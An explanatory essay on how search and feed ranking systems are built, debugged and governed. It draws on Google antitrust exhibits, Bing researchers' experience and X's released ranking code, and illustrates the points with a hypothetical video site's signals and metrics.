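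The notes of this call, and of a similar one with Pandu Nayak, are redacted summaries rather than transcripts of sworn testimony. *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice's list of court exhibits, shows that they were exhibits in the remedies hearing, where Google was resisting proposals to share its search data with rivals. Google's lawyers joined both calls. Kim stressed that the signals took great effort to tune and that a rival with the data could easily copy them. Both points supported Google's argument against sharing, so he may have made the work sound more manual than it is. But Nayak had described the same general approach in court in 2023, saying that Google doesn't hand its ranking as a whole to large models.

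### How engineers adjust a signal

A ranking signal is a number that describes a page or how well it fits a query. Google's engineers often turn a raw measurement into a signal with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for low values, rises around a threshold and levels off near 1.

Suppose Marlow penalises videos that many viewers leave within ten seconds. If x is the share of viewers who leave and m is the threshold, the penalty might be

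penalty = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − m))).

With the threshold m set to 0.6, a video that 40% of viewers leave early gets a penalty of 0.02, and one that 80% leave early gets 0.98. An engineer notices that a good tutorial has dropped in the ranking. Its first shot shows which washer to buy, so 70% of viewers leave early, and the penalty is 0.88. Raising m to 0.8 cuts the tutorial's penalty to 0.12, while a teaser that 95% of viewers leave early still gets 0.95.

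The name "hand-crafted" is slightly misleading, because engineers fit most of these signals statistically to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels, and only sometimes pick the midpoint of a curve themselves. A signal fitted to clicks can still be easy to repair, since it has one curve with a few settings.

Engineers also need to see which signal caused a bad result. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes on Nayak's call, he searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging window. It showed how the system had interpreted the query, for example by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", and listed the ten results with a score for each main signal and a final score. An engineer can select two results and compare them signal by signal. At Marlow, a window like this might show that the teaser scored higher than the tutorial only on clicks.

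Nayak also described a repair that began with a single bad result. After reports that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denier, Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. A general rule in favour of varied results wouldn't have worked, because variety may help someone who searches for "Michael Jordan" but not someone who asks whether the Holocaust happened.

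### Why NavBoost doesn't contradict Google's view of clicks

Google avoids simply predicting clicks, which it considers a poor and easily manipulated proxy. It can still use NavBoost, which consists of click counts, because its ranking also depends on other things.

*Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reports Eric Lehman's testimony that NavBoost is "just a big table". For a given query, the table might record two clicks on one page and three on another. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that NavBoost, along with signals for topic, links and location, helps cut tens of thousands of pages to several hundred. Machine-learning models then adjust the scores of the remaining pages.

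Suppose Marlow ranks results for "dripping tap" by adding three signals, each between 0 and 1.

| Video | Relevance | Quality | Clicks | Total | Total without clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap tutorial | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Plumber teaser | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

If the teaser's maker buys thousands of clicks, its click signal can rise only to 1 and its total to 1.6, so the tutorial still ranks first. Engineers can also remove the click column and see what changes.

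If Marlow instead trained the whole ranker to predict clicks, the teaser would rank above the tutorial because its chance of a click is 30%, compared with 10% for the tutorial. Quality would count only as far as it helped to predict clicks. If good videos tended to have dull titles, the model could even learn to rank videos lower for showing signs of quality, and the fault would not be in any single column.

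A model trained on clicks also generalises to items nobody has used yet. If sensational titles attract clicks, the model will promote a new video with a sensational title before anyone has watched it. NavBoost is a table that covers only the queries and pages people have already used, so it has no counts for that video. This limits both the harm NavBoost can do and its usefulness. Testimony to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) described each click as a small hint with caveats, and Google has very little data for rare queries.

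Netflix's experience supports Google's caution. Thomas and colleagues recount that Netflix trained deep-learning recommenders that predicted clicks well but didn't improve subscriber retention.

NavBoost is one signal among many, but Grushetsky thought its influence was very large. Documents leaked from Google list parts of the ranking system but don't include the curves and thresholds, so outsiders can't check how far clicks can lift a page. DeepRank and other models also learn partly from clicks. Google may therefore depend heavily on clicks, but its design lets engineers see and limit their effect in at least one place.

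### The case for learning the whole ranking

The opposite approach is end-to-end learning, in which one model learns to rank directly from raw data, without hand-built signals. Its supporters can point out that people notice only some of the patterns that matter, and that a threshold someone chose in 2015 may be wrong by 2025. Hand tuning also takes a lot of work. Kim said that topicality, Google's measure of how well a page matches a query, was in constant development until about 2020.

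Google's history gives this argument some support. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that for years the company declined to use AI in ranking because it wanted people to build and understand the system. That changed in 2015 with RankBrain, which Nayak called the biggest single improvement in search quality he could remember. DeepRank, which uses the language model BERT, was the biggest improvement since.

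Nayak's example was the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". The old system returned a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, Google returned one about whether a friend or relative can collect them. Engineers would struggle to write a rule for the word "someone" that worked across millions of queries.

These gains show that learned signals can improve a ranking, but they don't show that a fully learned ranker would be even better. Google uses the models' outputs as additional ranking signals and balances them against others, such as page quality. Nayak said it would be "risky" to turn everything over to deep learning.

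There is less evidence about how hard repairs are. Kim argued that Microsoft's reliance on complex machine learning makes Bing hard to fix, that deep learning has made this worse, and that Google therefore has a big advantage. But he was describing a competitor's largely proprietary system, and the notes contain no figures. A useful comparison would measure how long each company takes to fix a fault and how many other results each fix makes worse. Google's raters score Bing lower, but that doesn't show Bing is harder to fix, since the two companies also differ in their data and indexes.

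Google has also looked for a compromise. According to Nayak, engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining these with the traditional signals gave better results. Kim mentioned a version called eDeepRank, meant to make a language model's signals more transparent in this way, though he didn't know the details. If this works well, a company can inspect its system while giving up less accuracy. But the parts have to account for the original score. If a Marlow model gives a video 0.8 and the visible parts add up to only 0.5, engineers still can't explain the remaining 0.3.

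Google's design may already have changed. In January 2025 Nayak said the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with large language models playing a larger role in finding, ranking and displaying results. One concern was the computing time these models need.

### What X still sets by hand

Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to release X's new ranking code within a week and then update it monthly with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In its notes to the code, X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics (rules of thumb). A model built on the same design as X's chatbot Grok now predicts each person's behaviour from their past actions. X says the change greatly simplifies its data pipelines and servers, but gives no evidence in the notes that people like the feed better.

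X uses a model to predict how users will behave, but people still decide how much each behaviour counts by setting the weights in the ranking formula. People also design the later score adjustments and the filters.

Without hand-made features, engineers have fewer ways to make a precise repair. If the model overestimates how many people will reply to insults, engineers can see the inflated prediction but have no hand-made feature to correct. They can lower the weight on replies, but this also demotes friendly conversations. They can also add a filter for insults, or retrain the model and check what else has changed.

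X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which makes inspection easier. An engineer can rerun one post with the same user history and investigate its score alone. However, the score can't account for five candidates making the same joke. X also released a small trained model so that outsiders can run the code from start to finish. They can learn how the parts fit together, but the small model may rank posts differently from the one on the live service.

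### Separate labels for separate faults

Engineers can inspect a metric as well as a ranking system. If a result looks good but gets a low score, either the engineers have missed a fault in the result or the metric is wrong. Thomas and colleagues argue that a team should be able to investigate both possibilities, and that this can justify choosing a simpler metric even if it measures quality slightly less well.

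Reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, can be hard to interpret. If the first result is relevant, the score is 1 whether the second is excellent or useless, so engineers can't explain the score by reading the second result.

Bing's debugging tools show labels for several aspects of each page instead of a single score. Suppose Marlow has two videos about boiler repairs, and raters score each one from 0 to 4.

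| Video | Topic | Up to date | Trustworthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide for a discontinued boiler | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Recent film about home heating | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The two videos have the same average but different faults. Fixing the first requires a better signal for freshness, and fixing the second requires better matching with the query. Engineers can also argue more easily about whether a video is up to date than about whether it deserves a 2. Separate labels take more of the raters' time, though, and someone still has to decide how to combine them. The advice comes from the researchers' experience at Bing, not from an experiment.

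Individual results are better for finding faults than for measuring progress. For a time, Bing tested its search engine on different queries every day to catch news and sporting events. This helped engineers diagnose problems, but the scores varied so much from day to day that they were largely useless for reporting. Bing later changed the queries less often.

Detailed records help when a metric changes for no obvious reason. Nick Craswell, one of the paper's authors, worked on a communication tool whose daily user rating stayed steady for 200 days and then declined. The team had also recorded software versions, usage and log volume, so he could quickly check whether the cause was a faulty feature, a change in how people used the tool or a logging error.

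### Launch review by people who didn't build the change

An engineer who has spent six months on a feature will find it hard to see an ambiguous test as a failure. Companies can reduce this problem by having someone else make the final decision.

In 2017, for example, Google cut the click history that NavBoost uses from 18 months to 13. Nayak testified that he took part in the launch decision but didn't actively work on the change, and that he wouldn't have approved it without adequate experiments. A document at the trial listed a test on random traffic, a side-by-side test and a live test, which mixed results from both versions into one list and used people's clicks to decide which version was better.

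A reviewer can check whether such tests agree and ask questions that a builder has little reason to ask, such as which queries got worse.

But a reviewer who shares the builder's targets isn't fully independent. If both get a bonus when minutes watched go up, requiring the reviewer's approval will do little to stop Marlow from releasing a feature that keeps people up at night. The case for outside review also rests on experience rather than experiments. Google tested the shorter click history, but nobody tested whether Nayak's part in the decision made it better. A company could test this by having two panels, one with the builders and one without, judge the same past experiments, and then comparing their decisions with long-term results.

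### Competing metrics and their owners

Thomas and colleagues propose basing decisions on several metrics, even conflicting ones, as one remedy for Goodhart's law. For example, a ranking team might try to increase clicks while a team that puts answers directly on the results page tries to increase abandonment (searches that end without a click).

Suppose 1,000 searches lead to 600 clicks and 400 abandonments, and a new answer box changes this to 450 clicks and 550 abandonments. The ranking team, which counts clicks, sees a 25% loss, while the answers team, which counts abandonments as successes, sees a gain of almost 38%. The teams then have to ask whether the people behind the extra 150 abandonments found their answer or gave up, which a short survey could help settle. A combined score could hide that question. Revenue creates a similar conflict at Bing, where the desire for more of it has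 sometimes led to more adverts and lower quality, but ignoring adverts altogether would bankrupt the company. Thomas and colleagues judge from experience that these conflicts need careful management but are better than a single number that nobody can interpret.

Bing also examines a new metric before adopting it. It checks offline metrics, like its online ones, against past changes whose outcomes it already knows. It also checks them using labels from people judging their own searches. These people include employees, contractors who go through their search history, and users who press a feedback button on Bing. Because they know what they were looking for, they could catch errors like the "mahjong" one.

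Bing can test individual metrics on examples that reflect its policies, such as spam that a good metric must recognise, and it adds harder examples as its metrics improve. Its checklist covers cost, day-to-day stability, how the metric would affect teams' incentives, and whether Bing should measure the thing at all. However, Thomas and colleagues don't test whether companies that use such a checklist choose better metrics.

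Another safeguard against bad incentives is to separate the people who own a metric from those rewarded for raising it. If Marlow's ranking team controls the satisfaction survey, it can change the wording, ask people at a happier moment or filter out "unreliable" answers. Each change may seem reasonable but can raise the score without improving any videos. A separate owner has less reason to make such changes. When a change is necessary, that owner can publish it and recalculate old scores. Accountants and auditors divide their work for similar reasons, but the case for doing so with ranking metrics rests on this analogy rather than a controlled comparison.

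One drawback of separate ownership is that an owner far from the product may defend a metric long after engineers have found its faults. Bing's attachment to nDCG reached board level, so moving the metric to another department wouldn't have solved the problem. Engineers need a way to submit examples of the metric failing, and the owner needs a fixed date for deciding whether to keep it.

### Retiring signals and metrics

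Nayak said Google may discontinue a signal because engineers have developed a better one, because it performs poorly, or because it has become less effective as the internet has changed. The last reason applies especially to signals that publishers have learned to imitate.

Engineers can test a signal by switching it off for some traffic and comparing the results, a method known as ablation. The results can be misleading when signals overlap. Suppose Marlow has two ways to detect bought likes. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still catches the fraud, but removing both lets fake likes back in. The team should remove one, then repeat the test before removing the other. A signal that guards against a rare attack may also look useless in a month without one, so engineers should test it on past attacks too.

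Retiring a metric is harder because people's plans and reputations depend on it. If Marlow has celebrated rising minutes watched for three years, switching to satisfaction may make some of that progress look worthless. Marlow could immediately stop rewarding minutes but report both metrics for a few months. After that, it could keep tracking minutes as a diagnostic, since a sudden fall might still reveal a broken video player.
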